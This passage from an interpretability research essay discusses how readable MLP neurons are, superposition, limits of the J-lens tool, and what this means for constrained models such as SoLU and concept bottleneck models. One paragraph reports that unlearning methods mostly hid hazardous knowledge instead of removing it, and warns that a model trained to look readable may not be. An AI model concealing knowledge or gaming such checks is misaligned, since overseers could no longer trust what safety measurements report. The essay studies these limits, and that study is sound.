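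Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is narrower than claiming that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. The "John" neuron passes their test, but a reader can't tell from its label whether the model is representing software or scripture. The reader has to get that from other neurons or from the prompt.

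They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, as the redundancy seen in ablation experiments would suggest. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so knowledge spread over many units can still be readable.

The 1% figure depends on the J-lens, the tool they used to read each neuron's vector. It estimates which concepts a vector represents from the vector's average effect on later parts of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to that average, and that filtering them out makes the tool more reliable. If the J-lens misses a neuron's second concept, the true figure is higher.

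Readable neurons would not make the whole model readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the hidden state, which has to hold the results of many layers in relatively few numbers, but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition throughout the model would create too much interference. If she is right, the neurons could be readable while the hidden state still mixes features. However, the SoLU result, in which suppressing spread-out features hurt performance, is some evidence for superposition in the neurons.

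### What this changes for constrained models

If the neuron studies are right, there is less reason to impose constraints. The extra compute for weight-sparse training, for example, is hard to justify if people can already read most neurons in an ordinary model. Gains from earlier constraints may also need to be measured against a new baseline. The raters in the SoLU study had only a minute or two for each neuron. With 2026 tools, both the ordinary and the SoLU models might score much higher, and the gap between them could shrink.

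There is also less reason to assume that a readable unit must have a hidden counterpart, an assumption that depends partly on superposition. If ordinary training gives most neurons one main function without any pressure to do so, readable units can exist without features having been pushed elsewhere.

Clean neurons in Qwen or InceptionV1 are no evidence against leakage in concept bottleneck models. People label an ordinary neuron after training, so they can choose a label that fits what it learned, but a concept unit gets its label before training, which can then make the unit encode other information. Also, neither the coin-flip leak nor the one in the odd-or-even digit model needed superposition.

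Training can also change what a measurement means. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Those methods don't constrain single units, but they show how a network can satisfy a training objective while keeping what the objective was meant to remove. The high scores in the neuron studies come from models that were not trained to be readable, so they don't show that a model trained to score well on readability would be readable.

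Researchers could, however, run the same tests on a matched pair of models, one constrained and one unconstrained. Suppose keeping only the strongest 8% of activations raised the loss by 3% in the unconstrained model and by 10% in the constrained one. The constrained model would then depend more on weaker activations, which people tend to overlook, even if its strongest activations were easier to label.
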